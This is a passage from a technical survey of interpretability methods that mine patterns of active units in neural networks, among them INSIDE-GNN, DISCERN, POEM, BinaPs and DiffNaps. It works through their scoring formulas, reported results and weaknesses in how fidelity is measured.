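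The gain on birdsong shows that the activations contain information about mistakes, and that the network's final answer doesn't use this information. The gain doesn't show that the units in an error backbone cause the mistakes, or that patterns are the best way to use the information. An ordinary classifier trained on the same activations to predict mistakes would be a useful comparison.

### Filters active in the important parts of an image

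An image activates many units that may have nothing to do with its label, such as those that respond to the background. Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (*Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, 2023) used Grad-CAM to try to exclude these units before mining. Grad-CAM is an attribution method that produces a heatmap of the regions that mattered most for a prediction.

1. Make a heatmap for each image and cut out the patches with the highest values.
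2. Blank out these patches in the image in turn, and keep adding patches to the list until the class score hardly changes from one to the next.
3. For each patch on the list, find the filters in the last convolutional layer that are most active inside it. These filters and the predicted class form one row of the table.
4. Within each class, find the sets of filters that occur in at least half of the rows. Then count the same sets across all classes.
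5. Make rules from sets of filters to classes, and keep the ten with the highest product of support and confidence for each class.

A set of filters is class-specific if it appears in rules for only one class, and class-shared if it appears in rules for several. On ImageNet, two filters of ResNet50 were shared by huskies, malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs, which look similar. A group in VGG16 was shared by artichokes, pineapples, figs, sea anemones and bees. Another group in ResNet50 was active on patches showing fish, but also on two patches from images of ambulances. A group that is active on such different objects may respond to a shape or texture they share, or it may be another case of polysemanticity.

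Meynen and colleagues also ran an intervention test in which they set the activations of each class's selected filters to zero and measured the network's accuracy on that class. They compared their method with random selection and with an earlier method that Oramas helped develop, which finds class-specific units but not shared ones. The table gives the average number of filters removed per class and the remaining accuracy.

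| Choice of filters | VGG16: filters / accuracy | ResNet50: filters / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0 / 71.6% | 0 / 76.1% |
| Random | 10 / 71.4% | 10 / 76.1% |
| Mining, top 5 filters per patch | 6.8 / 55.2% | 6.8 / 71.1% |
| Mining, top 10 filters per patch | 10.2 / 45.7% | 10.2 / 68.6% |
| Mining, top 25 filters per patch | 8.8 / 53.9% | 8.8 / 71.3% |
| Earlier method | 5.4 / 50.5% | 5.4 / 69.7% |

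Mining with the top ten filters per patch lowered accuracy the most, which Meynen and colleagues take as a sign that mining finds important filters effectively. But it also removed nearly twice as many filters as the earlier method. In VGG16, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points per filter removed with mining and by 3.9 with the earlier method. In both networks, mining with the top five filters per patch removed more filters than the earlier method but lowered accuracy less. The earlier method was therefore better on this test at finding the few filters that matter most to one class. Mining can also find filters that several classes share, but this test doesn't show whether it identified those correctly, because it measures one class at a time.

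## How is a pattern of neurons translated into familiar terms?

A rule such as "when units 1 and 6 are active, the network predicts that the molecule is toxic" can be accurate but useless to a chemist, because the numbers 1 and 6 mean nothing outside the network. Someone first has to describe the inputs that activate those units. With ExplaiNN, people had to do this by interpreting generated pictures. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) describes INSIDE-GNN, a method from 2022 that mines the data twice instead. It first finds sets of units that are active together, then searches for familiar properties shared by the inputs that activate them, which gives a redescription of those inputs.

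### Activations in a graph neural network

INSIDE-GNN works on graph neural networks (GNNs), whose inputs are graphs, meaning sets of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the chemical bonds are edges. Each node starts with a vector that encodes only its label, such as "carbon". Every layer then computes a new vector for the node from its own previous vector and those of its neighbours:

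$$\mathbf{h}_v^{\ell} = \text{ReLU}\Big(W_\ell \sum_{w \in N(v)} \frac{e_{w,v}}{\sqrt{d_v d_w}}\; \mathbf{h}_w^{\ell-1}\Big).$$

Here *N*(*v*) contains node *v* and its neighbours, *e*<sub>*w*,*v*</sub> is the weight of the edge between nodes *w* and *v*, *d*<sub>*v*</sub> is the total weight of the edges at *v*, and *W*<sub>ℓ</sub> is a matrix that the network learns. After one layer, an atom's vector depends on the atoms bonded to it, and after two layers on atoms up to two bonds away. A node's ego-graph is the part of the graph within ℓ steps of it. To classify a whole graph, the network combines the vectors of all its nodes.

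The activation matrix has one row per node, not one per graph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 20 units on six datasets. Three contain small molecules, labelled by whether they may act against HIV (Aids), can pass from the blood into the brain (BBBP) or tend to cause mutations (Mutagen). Two contain proteins (DD and Proteins). The sixth, BA2, is artificial, and each of its graphs contains either a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a ring of five nodes. Mutagen has 4,337 molecules with about 30 atoms each, so its matrix for one layer has roughly 131,000 rows and 20 columns.

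An activation rule *A* → *c* links a set of units *A* to a predicted class *c*. A graph activates the rule if at least one of its nodes has all the units in *A* active, regardless of whether that node's other units are active. The rule's support is the set of graphs that activate it and that the network assigns to *c*.

### Measuring how surprising a rule is

INSIDE-GNN ranks rules by their subjective interestingness, which is how interesting they are given what the analyst already knows. A background model represents this knowledge as a table of probabilities, where *P*(*v*, *k*) is the probability that unit *k* is active on node *v*. Initially, the model is based only on how many units are active on each node and how many nodes activate each unit. Many tables would fit these totals. INSIDE-GNN uses the one with maximum entropy, which is the most uncertain, because any other would add information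 that the totals don't contain.

A rule is informative if its units are active where the background model doesn't expect it. Its information content is

$$IC(A \to c) = \sum_{G \,\in\, \text{support}} \; \max_{v} \; \sum_{k \in A} -\log_2 P(v,k) \text{ bits},$$

where *v* ranges over the nodes of *G* that activate the rule. An active unit contributes 0.15 bits if its probability was 0.9, and 4.3 bits if it was 0.05. When several nodes of a graph activate the rule, only the most surprising one counts.

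Long rules collect more bits but are harder to take in. INSIDE-GNN therefore divides the information content by a description length, which is 1 plus 0.6 for each unit in the rule:

$$SI(A \to c) = \frac{IC(A \to c)}{1 + 0.6\,|A|}.$$

The value of 0.6 is a choice that slightly favours short rules. The final score compares the two classes. INSIDE-GNN computes *SI* separately on the graphs that the network assigns to *c* and on those that it assigns to the other class *c*′, and subtracts:

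$$\text{score}(A \to c) = \omega_c\, SI_c - \omega_{c'}\, SI_{c'}.$$

The weights ω compensate for unequal class sizes. If one class has 400 graphs and the other has 1,600, the smaller class has a weight of 4 and the larger a weight of 1.

### The rule for units 1 and 6

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues illustrate the calculation with four graphs, 21 nodes and six units. The network assigns graphs 1 and 2 to one class and graphs 3 and 4 to the other. Units 1 and 6 are active together only on two nodes of graph 1 and one node of graph 2.

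| Graph | *P* for unit 1 | *P* for unit 6 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.10 |
| Total | | | 3.13 |

The description length is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. No graph in the other class activates the rule, so there is nothing to subtract, and the score is 3.13 / 2.2 = 1.42. (The printed probabilities seem to be in the wrong columns. Unit 1 is active on only 5 of the 21 nodes but has the highest values. Matching the columns to the units' actual frequencies gives 3.85 bits and a score of 1.75.)

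After selecting the best rule, INSIDE-GNN adds it to the background model by setting *P* to 1 for the rule's units on every node that activates it. The rule's information content drops to 0, and similar rules lose most of theirs. For example, with the printed probabilities, a rule made up of units 1, 2 and 6, which are active together on two nodes of graph 1, would have scored 1.03 before the update. Afterwards, only unit 2 is still surprising, and the score is about 0.3. The algorithm then searches for the next best rule.

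The search is exhaustive, although it skips any set of units whose extensions could not beat the best score so far. Unlike CIE, it can therefore find units that are informative only in combination. But it can be slow, with run times from three minutes on BA2 to 59 hours on DD. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues kept at most ten rules per layer and class, and only those with a score above 10. Aids, BBBP and Mutagen each produced 60 rules, the most that these settings allow, so more rules may have scored above 10.

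A score of 10 is also easy to reach in a large dataset, because information content adds up over graphs. Suppose 1,050 graphs of one class and 1,000 of the other activate a two-unit rule that contributes 4 bits per graph. The 50 extra graphs alone give a score of (50 × 4) / 2.2 = 91. This helps explain why some of the rules that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues found were about equally common in both classes.

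### Mining a second time for a description

Each rule divides the nodes into those that activate it and those that don't. Subgroup discovery can use this division as a new target column and search for features associated with it. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues score the candidates with WRAcc and use two kinds of description.

The first consists of numerical conditions. Each node is described by its number of neighbours, the number of triangles it belongs to, how many of its neighbours are linked to each other, and how often it lies on the shortest path between other nodes, along with sums and averages of these values over its neighbours. The miner then searches for ranges of values typical of the nodes behind the rule.

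The second kind of description is a subgraph, such as a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens. The gSpan algorithm lists the subgraphs that occur frequently in a collection of graphs, and Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues adapted it to look for subgraphs with a high WRAcc. The positive examples are the ego-graphs of nodes that activate the rule, and the negative ones come from graphs in which no node does. For a rule in layer ℓ, the ego-graphs extend only ℓ steps, so that the description leaves out atoms too far away to have affected the units.

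### Houses and toxic molecules

On BA2, one rule with six units was active in 474 graphs that the network classified as containing a house and only 16 that it classified as containing a ring. The nodes that activated the rule each had two neighbours, which were not linked to each other, and one of those neighbours belonged to a triangle. This describes a bottom corner of the house, which is linked to the other bottom corner and a corner of the roof.

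The description had a WRAcc of 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. WRAcc can't exceed *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of rows that are positive, so a score of 0.24 is possible only if 40–60% of the rows are nodes that activate the rule. BA2 has about 25,000 nodes, and the bottom corners of its 500 houses are at most 4% of them, so the comparison must have used a more balanced selection.

A description that looks nearly exact in a balanced selection can be much less precise in the full data. Suppose 500 nodes activate a rule and 24,500 don't, and a description fits all of the 500 and 2% of the rest. In a balanced selection, its WRAcc is 0.245, close to the maximum of 0.25. In the full data, about half of the nodes it fits don't activate the rule.

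A description can also fit a rule well without being specific to a class. The best description of one rule for the house class was "two neighbours and no triangles nearby", with a WRAcc of 0.207, but Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't specific to houses. WRAcc measures only how well the description fits the nodes the rule covers.

The results on Mutagen are more interesting because the network learned from real chemistry. Several of the mined subgraphs were whole or partial toxicophores, which are groups of atoms that chemists associate with toxicity:

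- A nitrogen with two hydrogens is part of an aromatic amine.
- A nitrogen with two oxygens forms the core of an aromatic nitro group.
- A chain of six carbons is a fragment of a bay region or K-region, which are features of some molecules with several joined rings.

This suggests that the network's units respond to structures that matter for toxicity. But the fragments are less specific than the groups they belong to. A nitrogen with two hydrogens, for example, lacks the ring that makes an amine aromatic. Mining the molecules and their labels directly, without the network, might return many of the same fragments, and would give a baseline for how much the fragments reveal about the network rather than the dataset.

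Several rules on Mutagen also received the same subgraph as their description. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues offer three possible reasons: different units may do the same job, the rules may describe one structure from different central atoms, or subgraphs may be too crude to express how the rules differ. The analyst can merge the rules if the units are redundant, but merging them would hide a real distinction if subgraphs are too crude.

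### Generated graphs and clusters as alternatives

A method called XGNN skips the units and generates graphs that the network assigns to a class with high confidence. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used it to generate 40 graphs for Mutagen, and only one of them occurred in any real molecule. That graph was a carbon bonded to two other carbons and a hydrogen, which appears in 21,100 ego-graphs and is too common to help much in explaining what causes mutations. A mined subgraph always comes from real data, and mining can return several for one class, which is useful if molecules can be toxic for different reasons.

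Another option is to group the latent vectors instead of converting them to ones and zeros. *LatentFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) clusters molecules with similar vectors and displays the substructures that each cluster's members share. A chemist can follow how the clusters split and merge from layer to layer or during training, and can enter a substructure to see where the molecules that contain it are in the latent space. Clustering keeps the sizes of the activations, but it doesn't identify which units make a cluster's members similar. A substructure that all members share may also be just as common outside the cluster, like the piece that XGNN produced, so the chemist has to check by searching for it.

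### Do the rules account for the network's predictions?

A set of rules could be easy to describe but cover only a small part of what the network does. To check for this, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues counted how many nodes in each graph activated each rule, then trained a decision tree to predict the network's output from these counts alone. The table compares the tree's accuracy on unseen graphs with the share of graphs in the larger class, which is roughly how often always guessing that class would match the network's output.

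| Dataset | Tree agrees with network | Larger class |
|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 98% | 50% |
| Aids | 96% | 80% |
| BBBP | 89% | 76% |
| Mutagen | 87% | 55% |
| Proteins | 87% | 60% |
| DD | 86% | 58% |

The rules hold much of the information behind the predictions. The gain is largest on BA2 and smallest on BBBP, where always predicting the same class would already do well. Counting the nodes that activate each rule also helps, because some rules that occur in both classes can distinguish them once the tree can split on this count.

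But the tree uses the rules themselves, not their translations. If a chemist replaced "units 1 and 6 are active" with "contains a nitrogen and two hydrogens", the tree might agree with the network much less often. Geng, Zhao and colleagues make a general version of this objection in *LogicXGNN*. They argue that rule-based explanations of GNNs often measure fidelity in an intermediate vocabulary that users can't interpret, and neglect how well the final subgraphs match. An explanation may then seem faithful but be unreliable in practice. They propose a measure, data-grounded fidelity, to assess the explanation the user actually receives.

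### Removing the part of the graph behind a rule

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also used their rules to explain single predictions by turning each rule into a mask, which marks the part of the graph that supposedly matters. The simplest mask contains the nodes that activate the rule and the edges attached to them. Another contains only the five or ten edges closest to those nodes.

They assessed the masks with three measures, which are averages over all graphs:

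- **Fidelity** is the share of predictions that change when the mask is removed from the graph.
- **Infidelity** is the share that change when only the mask remains.
- **Sparsity** is the share of the graph outside the mask.

A good mask has high fidelity, low infidelity and a sparsity close to 1. Some versions of fidelity and infidelity use the fall in the predicted probability instead of a change of class. This fidelity differs from the fidelity reported for CIE, which was the agreement between an explanation's label and the model's.

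Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report that fidelity was on average 207% higher than that of the best competing method, or 231% higher with probabilities. The competitors included GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which learn masks by testing how changes to a graph affect the prediction. The table gives the results for the simplest masks and for masks of five edges. The last column shows the best of three competitors also limited to five edges.

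| Dataset | Node masks: fidelity | Node masks: sparsity | Five edges: INSIDE-GNN | Five edges: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 0.494 | 0.002 | 0.917 | 0.516 |
| Aids | 0.076 | 0.897 | 0.058 | 0.019 |
| BBBP | 0.336 | 0.870 | 0.260 | 0.125 |
| Mutagen | 0.833 | 0.731 | 0.629 | 0.305 |
| Proteins | 0.634 | 0.429 | 0.086 | 0.081 |
| DD | 0.567 | 0.769 | 0.421 | 0.085 |

The node masks on BA2 cover 99.8% of the graph. When the masked nodes are removed, the network classifies every graph as containing a ring. This changes all the house predictions but none of the ring predictions, so the fidelity is about one half. Deleting the whole graph would give the same fidelity without explaining anything. On Proteins, the masks cover more than half of the graph, and INSIDE-GNN's advantage nearly disappears when every method may remove only five edges. With that limit, INSIDE-GNN still comes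 first on all six datasets, by a wide margin on BA2, Mutagen and DD.

Part of this margin comes from how Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues chose the masks. For each graph, they selected the rule whose mask had the highest fidelity, so INSIDE-GNN could have many attempts. If 20 masks each had an independent 10% chance of changing a prediction, at least one would change it 88% of the time. Real masks overlap, so the effect is probably smaller. A fairer test would either choose the rule without looking at the result or give the competitors as many attempts.

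The five-edge result on BA2 also raises doubts about what fidelity measures. Removing larger masks rarely changed the network's ring predictions, which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues explain by noting that removing edges can't turn a ring into a house. Yet removing five edges changed 84% of the ring predictions to "house". The damaged graphs contained no new house, so the network must have been responding to something else in them. Fidelity therefore partly reflects how a network behaves on damaged inputs unlike those it was trained on.

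### When the mask is all that remains

INSIDE-GNN did less well on infidelity. On Aids, keeping only the node mask changed 81% of the predictions, compared with 1% for GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer's masks kept about half of each graph, which is an advantage in this test. Even with masks of five edges each, GNNExplainer had lower infidelity on all three small-molecule datasets (0.057 against 0.806 on Aids, 0.179 against 0.574 on BBBP, and 0.354 against 0.460 on Mutagen). INSIDE-GNN had lower infidelity on the two protein datasets.

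The nodes behind a rule therefore often matter for a prediction but are not enough to produce it. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest combining several rules in one mask. The network's response to small fragments also contributes to the problem. Several different methods had the same infidelity of 0.806 on Aids, so the network probably gives nearly all small fragments the same label, whatever they contain.

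Other papers define the same terms differently. In *ActiMine-GNN*, Raj and Mileo mine frequent sets of active units from the same kind of matrix and combine them in decision trees with at most four conditions per rule. They define fidelity as the share of predictions that stay the same when only the mask remains, and infidelity as 1 minus fidelity. Sparsity is the share of the graph that the mask keeps, so lower sparsity is better. Their fidelity of 0.91 on Aids would be an infidelity of 0.09 under the definitions above.

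Raj and Mileo also take low infidelity as a sign that the masked nodes are necessary for the prediction. But their infidelity score only re-expresses the result of keeping the mask, so it doesn't measure what happens when the mask is removed.

Even with the definitions aligned, the two papers report different results for the same competitor, GNNExplainer. Its masks on Aids keep half the graph in both papers, but they preserve 99% of predictions according to Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues and 49% according to Raj and Mileo. The networks have the same size and accuracy. GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight rather than a yes or no, so one possible cause is that the two teams applied these weights differently.

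### Building a graph to fit the units

INSIDE-GNN describes a rule using the inputs that activate it, but never passes the description back through the network. A subgraph could be common among those inputs without being what activates the units. *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with DISCERN, a follow-up method that builds a graph for each rule and checks it against the network.

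1. Start with a single node and try adding edges, one at a time.
2. Run the resulting graph through the network and measure how closely its activations match the units in the rule.
3. Measure how realistic the graph is, from how often such atoms bond to each other in the dataset and how many bonds they usually have.
4. Average the two scores, and continue the search from the most promising graphs.

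The search takes 20 to 50 seconds per rule. DISCERN's graphs were about 10% closer to the rules' units than gSpan's on the four datasets where the two could be compared. This gap is surprisingly small, given that only DISCERN was designed to optimise the match. The subgraphs mined by gSpan were closer to the units than graphs from a version of XGNN that did optimise the match.

DISCERN sometimes produces graphs that are not possible molecules, such as one containing a hydrogen atom with two bonds. Its graphs also depend on how it measures a match. For one rule linked to mutagenicity, gSpan found part of an amine group, and so did DISCERN with one of its three measures. With the second measure it produced ammonia, and with the third a vinylidene group, which contains no nitrogen. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that all of these are known to be toxic, but a chemist would draw different conclusions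 from them about what the units respond to.

Translation also loses some fidelity, as the follow-up shows by using DISCERN's graphs as masks. On Mutagen, removing masks taken directly from the rules lowered the predicted probability by 0.582 on average. Removing masks of about the same size based on one version of DISCERN's graphs lowered it by only 0.360. Some of this difference may arise because the direct masks were chosen for fidelity alone, while DISCERN's were chosen to balance fidelity and infidelity. DISCERN's masks did slightly better on infidelity (0.196 compared with 0.237).

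A generated graph can also mislead because it always has a definite shape and definite atoms. If a unit responds to any carbon, whatever it is bonded to, DISCERN still has to draw specific bonds, and a reader may think those bonds matter. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest adding a "wild-card" label for atoms whose type makes no difference.

In *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*, Kamal, Vincent and colleagues avoid impossible molecules by choosing a real example. They look for the median graph, the one with the smallest average distance to the other graphs that activate the rule, and then search inside it for the part that best matches the units. This graph is certain to be realistic and to activate the rule. But if a rule is active on two unrelated kinds of molecule, the median can represent only one of them.

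Kamal and colleagues also replace the exhaustive search for rules with two faster, approximate searches. These can find rules that include inactive units, such as a rule that requires unit 1 to be on and unit 6 to be off. One of the two, a beam search, keeps only the 20 best partial rules at each step. Like CIE, it may drop units that are informative only in combination.

Researchers can instead start with the familiar property. *Do graph neural network states contain graph properties?* (2024) trains simple classifiers, called probes, to test whether a GNN's latent vectors contain properties such as how central a node is. A probe can show that the information is present in a layer, but someone has to think of the property first. INSIDE-GNN starts from units associated with a prediction and chooses from a list of properties, though it can't find one that isn't on the list.

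### Naming the units before mining

POEM (Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, 2022), a tool for image classifiers, reverses the order of INSIDE-GNN's two steps. It first names the filters in the last convolutional layer and then mines combinations of those names, so the patterns are readable from the start.

1. A separate, pretrained model marks the objects, parts, textures and colours in each image.
2. POEM compares these regions with the places where each filter is most active, and names the filter after the concept with the greatest overlap.
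3. It then links a concept to an image if the concept is present, a filter with that name is highly active, and the concept covers at least half of the highly active area.
4. Three rule miners search for combinations of concepts that go with a predicted class. POEM ranks the rules by support times confidence, divided by the number of concepts.

The third step is stricter than checking what an image contains, because a photograph may show a bed while the filters respond to the curtains. A rule about beds would then describe the photograph rather than the network. A filter can also be highly active without affecting the prediction. In a longer thesis version of the work, Dadvar (2022) therefore also checks the gradients, which measure how much a small change in the filter's activation would change the class score.

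Dadvar and colleagues demonstrate POEM on a network that distinguishes bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms with 92.4% accuracy. The top rule is "if bed, then bedroom", with a support of 19% and a confidence of 99%. The dataset has equal numbers of each room type. If the network also classifies about a third of the images as bedrooms, this rule explains only a little over half of its bedroom predictions.

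Exceptions to a rule can be as useful as the rule itself. When the concept "tile" is present, the network usually predicts "kitchen", but in 14% of cases it predicts something else. POEM lets the user open these images to see whether they show tiled bedrooms, kitchens mislabeled in the dataset, or rooms that are hard to classify. It also separates images that break a rule from images that follow it but have a different true label.

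The quality of the rules depends on the names given to the filters. Dadvar found that an older method of naming filters, which used a fixed collection of images unrelated to the task, labelled part of the room classifier "bus". POEM avoids this by using images of the kind the network is meant to classify. But the marking model can still recognize only concepts it was trained on, so a user studying medical scans would first have to train it on medical concepts.

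Giving each filter one name also causes problems when a filter responds to several things. In the earlier example of two units that respond to wild boars, POEM might name one "lipstick" and the other "hedgehog". For a photograph of a wild boar, it would then discard both names because neither object is present, so it could not produce a rule about boars.

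## Can pattern mining cope with thousands of units?

INSIDE-GNN searches exhaustively for sets of active units (itemsets), and it took up to 59 hours on networks with only 20 units per layer. Many networks have thousands of units per layer. A layer of 20 units has about a million possible itemsets, while a layer of 4,096 has about 10<sup>1233</sup>. Limiting the size of the itemsets only partly solves this problem.

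| Units in the itemset | Layer of 20 units | Layer of 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 8.4 million |
| 3 | 1,140 | 11.4 billion |
| 4 | 4,845 | 11.7 trillion |
| Any number | 1.05 million | about 10<sup>1233</sup> |

A program that checked a million itemsets per second would need about three hours to check every triple in the larger layer and about 135 days to check every set of four.

Searching for a good collection of patterns, as ExplaiNN does, is harder still. Any combination of itemsets is a candidate, so even 20 units, which form 1,048,575 non-empty itemsets, allow 2<sup>1,048,575</sup> collections. ExplaiNN therefore builds its collection greedily.

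An analyst can also shrink the problem by choosing a few units in advance. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) does this for a language-model layer with thousands of neurons, keeping the eight whose firing rates differ most between two groups of tokens (pieces of text). This leaves 256 on/off combinations to examine. One combination, with a single neuron on and the other seven off, was 41 times as common in one group as in the other, and it occurred on words such as "the" and "and". But like NEUROLOGIC, this selection scores each neuron separately, so it can miss informative combinations.

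### What exact search can still do

An exact search can guarantee the best pattern without checking every itemset, because optimistic estimates show which extensions cannot win. If *p* is the overall share of positive rows, the upper bound on the WRAcc of any extension of an itemset *X* is

$$\text{bound}(X) = \frac{\text{positive rows that contain } X}{N} \cdot (1 - p).$$

Suppose half of the rows are positive, each unit is active on a random half of those, and the best pattern so far has a WRAcc of 0.02. The bound is 0.125 for a single unit, 0.031 for three units and 0.016 for four, so the search can skip itemsets of more than four units. With 20 units, it counts 6,195 itemsets out of about a million. With 4,096 units, it stops at the same size, but only after counting 11.7 trillion sets of four.

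Sparse activations make the bound much more useful. If each unit were active on only 5% of the positive rows and the best score so far were 0.005, the search could stop after the 8.4 million pairs. Whether exact search is practical therefore depends on the number of units, how often they are active, and how strong the best pattern is.

### The best subgroup at every size

WRAcc fixes in advance how much a subgroup's size counts against its purity. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, instead let the analyst set a minimum size and look for the subgroup above it in which the target deviates most. They measure deviation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes/no target with rate *q* in the subgroup and *p* overall, this is

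$$d = q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \log \frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Their main theorem assumes that the data divide into regions, called atoms, within which the target's distribution is constant. For any minimum size, the best subgroup then consists of whole atoms plus part of at most one other. Suppose 10% of inputs lie in an atom with a 90% error rate, 20% in one with an 80% rate, and the rest in one with a rate of about 36%, for an overall rate of 50%. The best subgroup covering 20% of the inputs is all of the first atom and half of the second, with an error rate of 85%.

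This greatly reduces the number of candidates, but choosing the best atoms is still intractable in the worst case. Yang and colleagues' algorithm, AtomSD, learns approximate atoms with a decision tree. It then adds or removes one atom at a time and trims one of them. The theorem guarantees the form of the best subgroup, but AtomSD may not find that subgroup.

On 19 datasets with five minimum subgroup sizes each, AtomSD had the highest deviation in 78 of 95 comparisons with four other methods. Yang and colleagues did not retune the other methods for each minimum size and scored them 0 when they returned no subgroup large enough, which made some of these wins easier. With the minimum at its lowest, 50 rows, AtomSD still won on 14 of the 19 datasets. However, its subgroups can be harder to read, because a union of atoms is a list of alternative rules.

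### What a heuristic gives up

If an exact search finds nothing, the analyst knows that no pattern meets the criteria, whereas a heuristic search may have missed one.

A heuristic's early choices can also lead to poor patterns later. Fischer and Vreeken (2021), in *Differentiable Pattern Set Mining*, observed this on DNA data with Slim, an older miner that follows the MDL principle and adds patterns one at a time. The data contained blocks of neighbouring regions that tended to be duplicated together. Slim found parts of these blocks early, then extended them into long patterns that occurred in few samples and had no clear block structure.

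Fischer and Vreeken's own method is a heuristic too, but it adjusts all the patterns at once.

### Turning the search into training

BinaPs (Binary Pattern Networks) is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. An ordinary autoencoder's hidden units are hard to read because each one mixes all the inputs with different weights. In BinaPs, every weight is 0 or 1 when the network processes a row, so each hidden unit's weights specify a set of items, or itemset.

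The network stores its weights in a matrix with one row per hidden unit and one column per item. Each weight *W*<sub>*ij*</sub> is a number between 0 and 1.

1. Draw a binary weight for each hidden unit *i* and item *j*, which is 1 with probability *W*<sub>*ij*</sub> and 0 otherwise.
2. For each hidden unit, count how many of its items are present in the row. Switch the unit on if the count reaches its threshold, which is learned but always at least two.
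3. Rebuild the row by writing a 1 for every item that belongs to at least one active hidden unit.
4. Compare the result with the original row, and adjust the stored weights and thresholds to reduce the error.
5. After many rounds, round the stored weights to 0 or 1 and read off one itemset per hidden unit.

Suppose a row contains *a*, *b* and *d*, and a hidden unit has the itemset {*a*, *b*, *c*} with a threshold of two. The unit switches on and outputs *a*, *b* and *c*, so the rebuilt row wrongly includes *c* and omits *d*.

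In a table where only 10% of entries are 1, a network could be 90% accurate by outputting only zeros. BinaPs therefore weights each missed 1 by 1 − α and each false 1 by α, where α is the share of ones. In this table, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. With this weighting, outputting all zeros gives the same total penalty as outputting all ones.

The threshold makes BinaPs tolerant of noise, like the "at least *k*" conditions in ExplaiNN, but a printed itemset can mislead a reader who ignores the threshold. On grocery orders, BinaPs found a pattern of dozens of fruits that customers bought in arbitrary combinations, and few orders can have contained all of them.

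### How binary weights can learn

Gradient descent improves a network through many small changes to its weights, each in the direction that reduces the error, but binary weights can't change by a small amount. If BinaPs rounded its stored weights before every pass, raising one from 0.30 to 0.31 would have no effect. With random draws, the item is included in the pattern in 31% of passes instead of 30%, so small changes can accumulate. BinaPs also keeps every stored weight at 1/*m* or above, where *m* is the number of items. Even a hidden unit that has lost all its items therefore gets one random item per pass on average, and may learn a new pattern.

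The on/off switch of a hidden unit causes another problem. Its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives training no direction. A common remedy, the straight-through estimator, treats the switch as if its slope were 1 when passing the gradient back. In BinaPs, this would penalise hidden units for mistakes in rows where they were off. Fischer and Vreeken therefore add a gate. If *g* is the incoming gradient, with negative values acting as penalties, the switch passes back

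$$\begin{cases} g & \text{if the hidden unit was on,} \\ \max(0, g) & \text{if it was off.} \end{cases}$$

An inactive unit can thus gain items but isn't penalised for an error it didn't cause.

The analyst must choose the number of hidden units, and finding the smallest number that works is intractable. Fischer and Vreeken used as many hidden units as there were items, and training removed the items from most of those units.

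### How far it scales

Fischer and Vreeken compared BinaPs with Slim and two other miners on five real datasets. They stopped any run that took more than three days or ran out of memory.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | BinaPs: patterns / time | Slim: patterns / time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 2,458 | 391 | 131 / 26 seconds | 281 / 2 seconds |
| Traffic accidents | 340,183 | 468 | 78 / 6 minutes | 12,261 / 21 hours |
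| Grocery orders | 2,704,831 | 1,235 | 328 / 44 minutes | 8,119 / 8 hours |
| News site clicks | 990,002 | 41,270 | 302 / 5 hours | did not finish |
| Human genomes | 2,504 | 226,623 | 42 / 9 minutes | did not finish |

BinaPs ran on a powerful graphics processor and the others on ordinary processors, so the running times reflect the hardware as well as the algorithms. But none of the others finished on the two widest tables, and a layer of 4,096 units is only a tenth as wide as the table of clicks.

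The number of rows matters as well. In artificial tables with 100 planted patterns, BinaPs recovered 75% of them exactly from 1,000 rows and nearly all from a few thousand. It also performed well when random flips added as much noise as there was signal.

### DiffNaps: patterns that separate classes

BinaPs ignores labels, so it may spend its patterns on items that occur together in every class. In 2024, Walter, Fischer and Vreeken, in *Finding Interpretable Class-Specific Patterns through Efficient Neural Search*, introduced DiffNaps, which connects the hidden layer to a simple classifier. The classifier predicts each row's label from the patterns present in it, and training reduces both errors together:

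$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \lambda \cdot \text{classification error} + \text{penalties}.$$

If DiffNaps were trained only to classify, it could learn a few patterns that are enough to predict the label and miss other differences between the classes. Training it to reduce the reconstruction error as well pushes it to describe the rest of each row. One penalty discourages long patterns, and another pushes the stored weights towards 0 or 1. After training, the classifier's weights show which class each pattern belongs to.

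Walter and colleagues planted patterns of 5 to 15 items in artificial tables with two classes, 10,000 rows and up to 100,000 features. They scored each method with a version of F1 that gives partial credit for finding fragments of a pattern. DiffNaps did clearly better than five other methods, although its score declined on the widest tables. PREMISE scored about 0.5 and exceeded the 24-hour limit on tables with more than 20,000 features. It did much better in Hedderich and colleagues' tests, which used shorter patterns, so these rankings depend partly on the kind of pattern planted.

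On real data, Walter and colleagues ranked the patterns by how strongly they indicated a class and measured how much of the data the top ones covered, which gives an area under the curve (AUC) between 0 and 1. On genome data with 225,000 features, DiffNaps scored 0.77 and a decision tree 0.46, while PREMISE did not finish. On a heart disease dataset with 45 features, the decision tree scored higher (0.62 against 0.56), but it needed about 7,000 patterns and DiffNaps needed 14. Walter and colleagues still recommend methods with guarantees for tables of up to about a hundred features.

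### DiffVersify: more coverage, many more patterns

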